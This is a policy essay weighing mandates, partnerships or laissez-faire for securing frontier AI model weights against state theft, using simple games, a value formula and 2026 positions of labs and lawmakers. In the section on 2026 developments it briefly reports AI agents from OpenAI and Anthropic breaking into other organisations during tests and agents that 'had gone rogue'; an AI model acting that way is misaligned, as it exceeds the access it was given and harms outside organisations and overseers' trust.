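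The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show how much guarding model weights would cost.

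### Three games between two labs

Whether labs will pay for security without a law depends on who benefits from it. Three simple games show why. In each, two labs decide separately whether to secure their models against a state, and doing so costs a lab 3. The numbers are illustrative and have no unit.

| Game | Both labs secure | One lab secures alone | Neither secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own losses | 1 each | 1 for the secure lab, 0 for the other | 0 each |
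| Shared benefit | 2 each | −0.5 for the secure lab, 2.5 for the other | 0 each |
| Weakest link | 2 each | −3 for the secure lab, 0 for the other | 0 each |

In the own-losses game, security reduces a lab's own losses by 4, for a net gain of 1 whatever its rival does, so both labs choose security unprompted. Supporters of laissez-faire see the industry this way when they argue that labs already have enough incentive.

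In the shared-benefit game, each lab that secures itself gives both labs 2.5, perhaps by slowing a foreign competitor that would take customers from both. Securing costs a lab 3, so it loses 0.5 by doing so, whether or not its rival does the same. Neither lab therefore secures itself, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. A mandate solves this if the penalty for not securing is more than 0.5. The labs should want such a law, because each would be 2 better off.

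Government help could also get labs to secure themselves in the shared-benefit game. If free vetting and testing cut a lab's cost from 3 to 2.4, the lab would gain 0.1 by securing itself even if its competitors didn't, so it would no longer need a law to make it act. A generous partnership can therefore replace a mandate here, but one that offers only advice probably can't.

In the weakest-link game, the two labs have similar models, so a thief needs to steal only one. Securing costs each lab 3. If both secure, each gains 5, for a net gain of 2, but a lab that secures alone loses the 3 it spent. A lab should therefore secure if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same, because its expected gain then exceeds the cost. A trusted inspector who checks both labs can provide that confidence, so a partnership with verification may be enough.

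Trust is harder to establish among more labs. With five, each will secure itself only if it thinks the chance that all four others will do the same is above 60%. If the four decide independently, each must be about 88% likely to do so. A single refusal also spoils the result for everyone, which is an argument for compelling the last holdout even if the rest don't need to be compelled.

All three games leave out everyone who isn't a lab. Even in the own-losses game, the labs have little reason to pay for protection against harm to the country, such as harm from the wartime backdoor Nevo describes.

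### Which game the evidence fits

Labs have good commercial reasons to keep out criminals and competitors, so the own-losses game fits SL1 and SL2, and probably much of SL3. The best evidence about higher levels is a change Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules for managing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic explains that its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to introduce stricter safeguards, including protection against theft of the weights, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example. The company also committed to pause if it could not introduce the safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

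According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, and SL4 is now among the recommendations for the industry. The company did not lower any of its existing protections. It argued that some of the old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because otherwise it might fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still separates company measures from industry measures.

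Anthropic kept the protections it had already paid for, which fits the own-losses game. It would not commit to SL4 unilaterally, so it evidently does not think that game applies there. If we take the company at its word, it is in the weakest-link game, where a lab will secure itself once it is sure the others will. But a lab in the shared-benefit game would have reason to make the same argument, because it does best when its rivals secure themselves and it doesn't.

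The government could learn more by offering every lab a voluntary SL4 inspection at the same time and publishing who accepted. In the weakest-link game, a lab should accept if it expects the others to. In the shared-benefit game, a lab would rather let its rivals go first, so it would find reasons to delay.

Former employees' accounts are less clear evidence against the own-losses game. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier labs who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow progress. DePue's remark about velocity was similar. These people saw how their companies made decisions, but they can't know what the companies would have done if their rivals had been secure. Managers in the own-losses game might also neglect security, simply because they would have to pay for prevention before they suffered any losses from a theft.

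Much depends on how similar the labs' models are. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, a thief who wanted those abilities could choose whichever lab was easier to rob, as in the weakest-link game. If one lab has an unreleased model far ahead of the others, its rivals' security can't make up for weaknesses in its own. Stealing that model could still hurt the rivals by strengthening a competitor they all face, which is closer to the shared-benefit game.

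At SL4, then, the evidence supports a mixture of the two games in which labs do not secure themselves unilaterally. One of Fist and colleagues' tests for AI policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. A partnership fails that test if it neither covers enough of the cost nor checks anyone's security, because the careful lab pays while its rivals share the benefit.

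### Large firms and small ones

A security law that covers only the biggest companies spares small ones, but spies may then target a small company with a good model. Mitch and colleagues advise making requirements proportional to a firm's level of risk and its capacity to comply. These two criteria can conflict, since a start-up with few staff may have trained a model worth stealing. Current proposals mostly use financial thresholds to decide which companies are covered.

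| Proposal | Whom it would cover | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 | Firms with, or seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that did | Reports on vetting, access controls, theft prevention and security incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents, including theft of weights |
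| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The same, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also a public risk plan that covers the security of weights, and a yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |
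| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year | The ability to shut the system down |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Rules against the most serious risks, which Anthropic's draft bill spells out as tests, safety plans and outside review |

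The FRONTIER Act is closer to a security mandate than its usual description as a bill about audits and disclosure suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish and follow plans that cover cybersecurity for their unpublished weights. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these plans. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Act doesn't name a security level, though, so the minimum could be SL2 or SL4.

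Each of the upper tiers requires a firm to meet both tests, so a lab that spent $5 billion on research but had not begun to sell anything would not need a security plan, even if it had the best model in the country. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training became cheap enough for a firm to build a dangerous model on $300 million, only Congress could bring that firm into the upper tiers. Spending on security also counts towards the AI spending test, so a firm just below the threshold could cross it by improving its defences.

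S. 5601, the bill from Banks and Gillibrand, leaves different gaps. The Vanguard USA reports that contractors would submit their security information with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. But the bill sets no security standard, so a contractor with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. Software companies that only build on a frontier lab's model would also have to file the same kind of reports as the lab, even though they may have no weights to guard.

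A lab could fall outside S. 5601 by giving up Pentagon work or by losing the Pentagon as a customer. In May the department signed new agreements with eight companies but not with Anthropic, and being left out does not make Anthropic's model weights less attractive to thieves. S. 4656, another Senate bill on military AI, avoids part of this problem. The text on GovInfo defines a covered contractor as any company that develops or provides a frontier model for the department, with no minimum contract.

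A capability threshold would be better than a financial one for deciding which labs must meet security requirements. Congress could keep the financial tests for audits and paperwork, and give a small lab with a dangerous model money for security or a secure place to keep the model. Exempting the lab altogether would spare it regulation but leave it exposed to spies.

### Closed developers and open ones

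Most security rules cost closed developers more than open ones, because closed developers have to guard their weights for as long as they are worth stealing, while open developers have to guard theirs only until they publish them. Closed developers also get more from the spending, because they are protecting something they plan to sell.

The FRONTIER Act reflects this difference by requiring security only for nonpublic weights. However, releasing an existing model's weights can count as a substantial modification, which would require the developer to publish a new report on the model's risks. The report costs little to produce, but an open developer might find it awkward to write because users can remove the model's safeguards.

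Under a partnership, vetting and secure data centres would mainly help companies with something to keep secret, so open developers would get less help, though they would also need less. If the government does nothing, closed developers pay for their own security and still lose some of their advantage to distillation. A mandate that restricted release would shift the burden to open developers, because they would lose their main product.

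### American firms and Chinese ones

American security laws can do little to raise a Chinese lab's costs. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a large enough model. That seems to include a Chinese lab with American customers, but an American auditor would have little chance of inspecting its data centre. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow American developers and give an advantage to Chinese competitors that don't have to comply.

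The warning is reasonable, but we also have to consider the advantage a theft would give the same competitors. Suppose security slows an American lab's research by 5%, so that it loses 0.6 months of progress a year. In the worked example, stealing a model moved the foreign state forward by three months. A mandate would therefore protect the American lead if it reduced the chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points a year. If the slowdown were only 1%, a reduction of more than four points would be enough. People who disagree about whether security "helps China" may have different guesses about how much a mandate would slow research and how much it would reduce the chance of theft.

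American firms also bear a burden when the government does nothing. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a sponsor of the bill said it is "incredibly expensive" for these firms to stay ahead, and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The bill would offer federal guidance and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence, so it is closer to partnership than to a mandate.

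Other policies may affect competition between American and Chinese labs more than any rule about lab security. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute. If that many chips did arrive, they would ease the Chinese labs' main shortage and could help them more than an American security law would.

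Congress could also raise Chinese developers' costs by closing markets to them. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. American firms would bear part of that cost, because those that built products on cheap Chinese models would have to replace the models or give up federal customers.

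### Whether incumbents want rules that exclude rivals

In September, Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown, asking in a post when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). A cynic would answer that they do so when the rules would hurt their rivals more. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A more innocent answer comes from the shared-benefit game, in which a rule that binds every lab leaves each of them better off.

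Two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, helped shape the AI laws in New York and Illinois, according to Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a news service. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that she therefore expects less industry resistance to a federal bill modelled on those laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that similar state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts.

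That shows influence, but a rule excludes rivals only if it burdens newcomers more than incumbents. The main proposals mostly do the opposite. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest duties on the largest developers and its lightest on companies that only use other firms' AI. Anthropic's framework would exempt any developer below both of its financial thresholds.

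The strongest support for the charge is the word "or" in Anthropic's framework, which means the rules would cover a company with no sales once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The same company would stay out of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers however much it spent. Anthropic's rule would therefore burden the sort of company that might overtake Anthropic. It is also the better security rule, because spies can steal from a lab before it sells anything, and a company that can spend $1 billion a year can afford a security team.

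The labs have more to gain from uniform rules and from limits on officials. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft bill would override some state AI laws. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause after the export-control letter in June, but it would protect Anthropic's competitors too.

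Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act will test the labs' motives for supporting the audits. In November she proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would remove the uniform national rules that the original bill promised. If the labs keep supporting the audits without that benefit, the cynical explanation will look weaker. If they stop, they probably cared more about overriding the states than about the audits.

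Incumbents have a better chance of excluding rivals through details that are still unwritten. For example, they could persuade the Under Secretary to require a kind of data centre that only they can build. The risk is greater under certification by an industry consortium, since the established labs would help write the standard and could expel a competitor for failing it. A partnership could also hurt newcomers, because a lab that officials leave out of vetting and intelligence briefings may look like a riskier supplier.

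Public guidance avoids favouring the companies officials already know. A House amendment from June (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on espionage and insider threats. If the Pentagon published the guidance, small labs could use it too. For binding requirements, the regulator could specify a result, such as the minimum time a thief would need to copy the weights, and let small labs meet it in cheaper ways than large labs do.

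## Working out a position from the answers

A reader's answers to the six questions may support different positions. Someone can believe that a theft would be disastrous and also that officials would misuse the power to prevent it. A simple formula helps to show which belief determines their position, though not whether that belief is true. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

### Turning the answers into numbers

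For each position, work out:

value = *r* × *x* − *c* − *g*

- *x* is the risk if the government does nothing: the chance of a serious theft in a given year times the harm it would do.
- *r* is the share of that risk the position removes, from 0 to 1.
- *c* is the cost in speed, openness and uneven burdens on competitors.
- *g* is the expected harm from misuse of government power.

All of these except *r* must be in the same unit, such as billions of dollars a year. Laissez-faire scores 0 because it removes none of the risk and adds no costs. States may still steal models under laissez-faire, and *x* should account for the security the labs would buy for themselves. A position with a negative score is worse than leaving the labs alone.

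| Question | Where the answer goes |
|---|---|
| How soon could a stolen model shift the balance between states? | The harm in *x* |
| Can a private company keep out a state intelligence service? | The chance of theft in *x*, and also *r* |
| Is the government competent to set and enforce security? | *r*, mainly for a mandate |
| Would the government keep to security once it had the power? | *g* |
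| What is openness worth, and how much of it would security take away? | *c* |
| Would the burden fall evenly on competitors? | *c* |

The second question affects *r* because partnership deserves a higher *r* if labs cannot protect themselves, and a mandate does if they will not.

Once the numbers are filled in, readers can see which position scores highest. They can then change one number at a time, within the range that seems plausible. If a different position comes out ahead, the answer behind that number is a crux.

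### A worked example

If a mandate has *r* = 0.6, *c* = 6 and *g* = 4, its value is 0.6*x* − 10. If partnership has *r* = 0.25, *c* = 2 and *g* = 1, its value is 0.25*x* − 3.

Partnership removes 0.25*x* more of the risk than laissez-faire and costs 3 more, so it beats laissez-faire when *x* is above 12. A mandate removes a further 0.35*x* of the risk and costs a further 7, so it beats partnership when *x* is above 20.

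Let one unit be $1 billion a year, and suppose again that a theft would do $1 trillion of harm. A 1% chance of theft each year then gives *x* = 10, and each extra percentage point adds another 10. Three people who agreed about everything else but put the chance at 1%, 1.5% and 2.5% would support laissez-faire, partnership and a mandate respectively, though nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to distinguish those figures.

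### Changing one answer at a time

The table starts from *x* = 25, where a mandate scores 5 and partnership 3.25.

| Change | Partnership beats laissez-faire above | Mandate beats partnership above | Best at *x* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | Mandate |
| *g* doubles for both | 16 | 28.6 | Partnership |
| *c* doubles for both | 20 | 31.4 | Partnership |
| Inspectors are poor, so a mandate's *r* falls to 0.4 | 12 | 46.7 | Partnership |
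| Labs refuse help, so partnership's *r* falls to 0.1 | 30 | 14 | Mandate |
| Officials misuse a partnership with secret terms, so its *g* rises to 3 | 20 | 14.3 | Mandate |
| Attackers are very strong, so *r* falls to 0.2 for a mandate and 0.1 for partnership | 30 | 70 | Laissez-faire |

Doubling *g* hurts a mandate more than a partnership because a mandate starts with a higher *g*. Distrust of government therefore usually favours partnership over a mandate, but distrust of informal pressure can favour a mandate instead. If partnership's *g* rises to 3, partnership is never the best choice, because a mandate becomes better than laissez-faire at about 16.7, before partnership does. The same happens when labs refuse help.

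The common argument that the government must step in because state attackers are so strong holds only if intervention would still work against them. Strong attackers make theft more likely, which raises *x*. If they raised it from 15 to 25 and nothing else changed, the best position would move from partnership to a mandate. But if they also got past most of the new defences, *r* would fall as in the last row, and at *x* = 25 neither form of intervention would be worthwhile. It therefore matters a great deal that RAND's experts disagreed about whether any defence could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

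At *x* = 25, four of the six changes produce a different winner. None does at *x* = 100, where a mandate always wins, or at *x* = 5, where laissez-faire always wins. Someone with an extreme view of the risk therefore has little reason to argue about inspectors or secret terms until that view changes.

Small changes can also add up. If *g* doubles and attackers are very strong, the thresholds rise to 40 and 100, so even at *x* = 100 a mandate only ties with partnership.

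### What the formula leaves out

The four numbers can affect one another, though the formula treats them as independent. Competent officials would raise *r*, but they might also be better at using their power for other purposes, which would raise *g*. A lab that fears a fine may stop telling the NSA about near misses, so a mandate could make partnership less effective. Or the two could work better together than either does alone, since each deals with a problem the other can't solve.

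Multiplying chance by harm also hides the difference between a likely loss and a ruinous one. A 20% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing 2,000 both give *x* = 20, but a country might pay much more to avoid the second because it might never recover from a loss that large.

The formula also ignores whether a choice can be undone. Suppose *x* is either 10 or 40, with equal chances, so that it averages 25. Suppose too that everyone will know which it is after a year. The scores over two years are:

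- A mandate that Congress can't repeal scores 5 in each year, or 10 in total.
- Partnership scores 3.25 in the first year. In the second, officials choose laissez-faire if *x* is 10, which scores 0, or a mandate if it is 40, which scores 14. The average is 7, so the total is 10.25.
- A mandate that Congress can repeal scores 5 in the first year and an average of 7 in the second, or 12 in total.

A permanent mandate is therefore worse than a year of partnership, even though a mandate is better when we look at one year alone. A mandate that Congress can repeal is best. For someone who doubts that Congress would ever repeal one, partnership is the better start in this example. But a theft can't be undone either, and if a state steals the weights during the year of partnership, the harm may continue long after a mandate begins. That is a reason to start with the mandate.

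### What changed in 2026

People in this debate say what they believe, but they also have businesses to run and elections to win. One way to test their stated reasons is to see what they did when the evidence changed.

Two developments in 2026 should have affected anyone's estimates. In April, Mythos Preview's results in AISI's tests showed that a thief could now do more harm with a stolen model. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations during tests.

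The intrusions are weaker evidence about theft because no spy was involved, but they show that the labs were sometimes wrong about which of their systems were sealed off. Lau and colleagues report that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. Labs may well guard their weights more carefully than their test machines, so the intrusions support only a slightly higher estimate of the chance of theft.

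### The White House

The White House moved only partly away from laissez-faire. Since returning to office, Trump had said the government should take a hands-off approach to technology companies, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). By May his officials had written an order on testing frontier models, and his chief economic adviser had compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

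Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could have been a blocker". The Washington Post reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous night (cited in Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). Görgen argues that Trump's reason did not fit the leaked draft, which was voluntary and ruled out licensing.

That is mostly right. But the draft would have given officials access to a model for 90 days before launch, and the order Trump signed twelve days later cut this to 30 days. The change is consistent with both his stated worry about speed and a concession to the three callers.

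Tina Nguyen of The Verge attributed the administration's new interest in oversight to three events, according to The Week's *AI*. Mythos had alarmed security officials, other countries had begun to write their own rules, and Sacks had lost his job as Trump's AI adviser in March. Alarm about Mythos is a better explanation than Sacks's departure, because the order was mainly about what models can do in cyberattacks and Sacks could still reach the president in May.

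Even so, the White House has not asked Congress for a security mandate. In July it was considering an independent body to vet models, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, but in September it chose a voluntary accord. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. On 3 December the companies that signed the accord committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. Like the rest of the accord, these standards respond to the intrusions rather than to the risk of theft.

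### OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its position twice. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the top AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and were talking about growth and beating China.

Then, on 9 September 2026, the company's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted the rules to include stronger cybersecurity protections and to cover only the handful of labs with the most capable models. He opposed using them to restrict open weights.

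His stated reason was the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the week before, so the timing fits, but it also fits other explanations. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that some of its own agents had gone rogue. A company in that position could gain from looking responsible, whatever it believed.

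OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, including some it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The endorsements are weak evidence of a change of mind, because the legislature had already passed all four bills and the governor signed two of them the same day. None of the bills is about guarding model weights. OpenAI's decision in August to move a quarter of its production engineers to security was a better sign, because it took staff away from other work. But it came after the Hugging Face incident, so embarrassment might have been enough to explain it.

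A harder test would be for OpenAI to support a specific security level in law. Lehane did not name one.

### Anthropic

Anthropic supported mandatory transparency in 2025 and asked for further requirements in June 2026. In an essay quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Amodei wrote that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed compulsory testing and outside evaluation, along with a separate duty to protect weights and training systems from outsiders and insiders. Labs would regularly test their own defences, then tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they had found and whether they had fixed them.

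The framework specifies no security level either, and calls only for protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Anthropic may be reluctant to promise more. RAND's SL5 depends on isolated networks, and Anthropic has written that it is sceptical these are feasible within one to two years.

In June, Anthropic said that Congress should override state laws only in return for a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. Its draft bill, which leaked in October, would override state laws but looked like a step back from that position. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and great enough to leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt or to cause losses above $1 billion. The draft did keep a duty to maintain "a robust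 security program", a spokesperson told AFP (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft read like business interests winning out over safety concerns. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested another possible reason for its weak emergency powers, in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit those powers because they distrust the president. Anthropic had good reason for such distrust after its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Its concern also predates the leak, since it had listed court enforcement among its proposed safeguards in June.

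But distrust of the president doesn't explain why the draft would override state laws, since state governments don't answer to him. Business interest could explain it, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. Politics could also explain it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't limit regulation. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

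Cimino said the company would change the draft's language on state laws, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported that a revision was coming. A revised bill that left stricter state laws in place would be some evidence against the business explanation, though by then the company would also be responding to bad publicity.

### Meta and Andreessen

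Meta's position has changed much less. Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before the cancelled signing in May, and Meta then signed the open-weights letter in July, published a model in August and joined the voluntary accord in September. These actions are consistent with his stated fear of concentrated power, and also with the interests of a company that gains when others build on its models. We can't infer from them what Meta thinks of a law that would protect unreleased weights without regulating release decisions.

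Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the largest investors in AI, has not visibly moved. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the top threat to start-ups. Andreessen later said that Biden administration officials had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and had warned him against funding AI start-ups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes this story, which is his own account of private meetings. If his account is accurate, he had a serious reason to expect a high *g*.

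His firm signed the open-weights letter too. According to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), the New York Times found that the firm and its two founders had given more than $115 million in the 2026 election cycle, making them the cycle's largest disclosed donor. Bloomberg reported that White House officials call the firm first when they plan anything involving AI. The White House denies this.

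Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), published while the June export controls were still in force, argued that the two founders had wanted access and power all along, since the president they backed was now shutting down AI models. That conclusion goes too far, because they may have disliked the controls and still thought Trump better than the alternative. Their donations don't show whether they acted from belief or financial interest. Someone who truly believes that regulation will ruin start-ups has good reason to spend money on preventing it, and so does someone who owns shares in them.

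### Members of Congress

Bills in Congress became more numerous and more ambitious. On 21 July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that combined testing before release with voluntary incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later. Before the midterm elections Warner led another bill with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described it as part of a push for more robust regulation. Senators from both parties began revising a 2023 AI bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to ban superintelligence. But Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

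Politics explains much of the timing. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice of candidate. After Democrats won both chambers, Rep. Lori Trahan began to strengthen the FRONTIER Act. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

Trahan may not have changed her mind, because bills are better evidence of what their sponsors think can pass than of what they believe. A legislator who wanted a strict law all along would still write a moderate bill when she needed Republican votes and a stricter one when she needed fewer.

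### What conduct cannot prove

Belief, commercial interest and politics are hard to separate because they all changed together in 2026. Within about eight months, the models improved sharply, several labs had embarrassing accidents, two of them prepared to sell shares, and the country held an election. Any of these could have caused almost any change of position that autumn.

Someone's stated belief is most useful as evidence when it conflicts with their interest. If a lab paid for SL4 before its rivals did, or asked for a rule that hurt its own best product, we would have good reason to believe what it said. Few public moves in 2026 came close to that.

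Motives also don't settle who is right, because none of the four numbers depends on why anyone wants it to be high or low. A lab may want a mandate because it would burden a competitor, and *x* may still be high enough to justify one. Motives matter when we have to rely on someone's word. If a lab that opposes a rule says that compliance would cost $1 billion, a reader should look for another estimate before using that figure for *c*.

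Labs' conduct can still be direct evidence about the numbers. If labs accept the government's offer of vetting and then fix the weaknesses it reveals, partnership should get a higher *r*, whether they acted out of patriotism or to please investors.

### Common mistakes

It is easy to count one effect twice. If vetting keeps foreign researchers away from the weights and slows their work, someone might count this once as a loss of speed and again as a loss of openness. If the error adds 2 to a mandate's *c* at *x* = 25, the mandate's score falls from 5 to 3, and partnership wins with 3.25. Supporters of a mandate can make the same mistake with harm. A rival's gain from a stolen model and America's loss of its lead may be the same event described in two ways. Counting both could raise *x* from 15 to 25 and make a mandate look best when partnership is.

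Another mistake is to treat model testing as lab security. Anthropic put the two in separate parts of its framework, but people in political arguments often call both "security". The White House framework that CBS News described in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* is for testing. If such a programme removed 5% of the risk of theft and had the same *c* and *g* as partnership, *x* would have to exceed 60 for the programme to be worth having as protection against theft. It might still be well worth having for other reasons, such as finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but those benefits belong in a separate calculation.

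People within the same camp also disagree. Among supporters of regulation, Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable", while the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while OpenAI warns against turning safety rules into a policy on open weights. More than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition in July for an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, although Meta's chief executive has been one of the main opponents of new restrictions. The government is divided too. According to Görgen, the Washington Post reported that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were fighting over who would control the testing of models. It is therefore safer to ask what a particular person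 has said about *r*, *x*, *c* and *g* than to infer it from their company or party.
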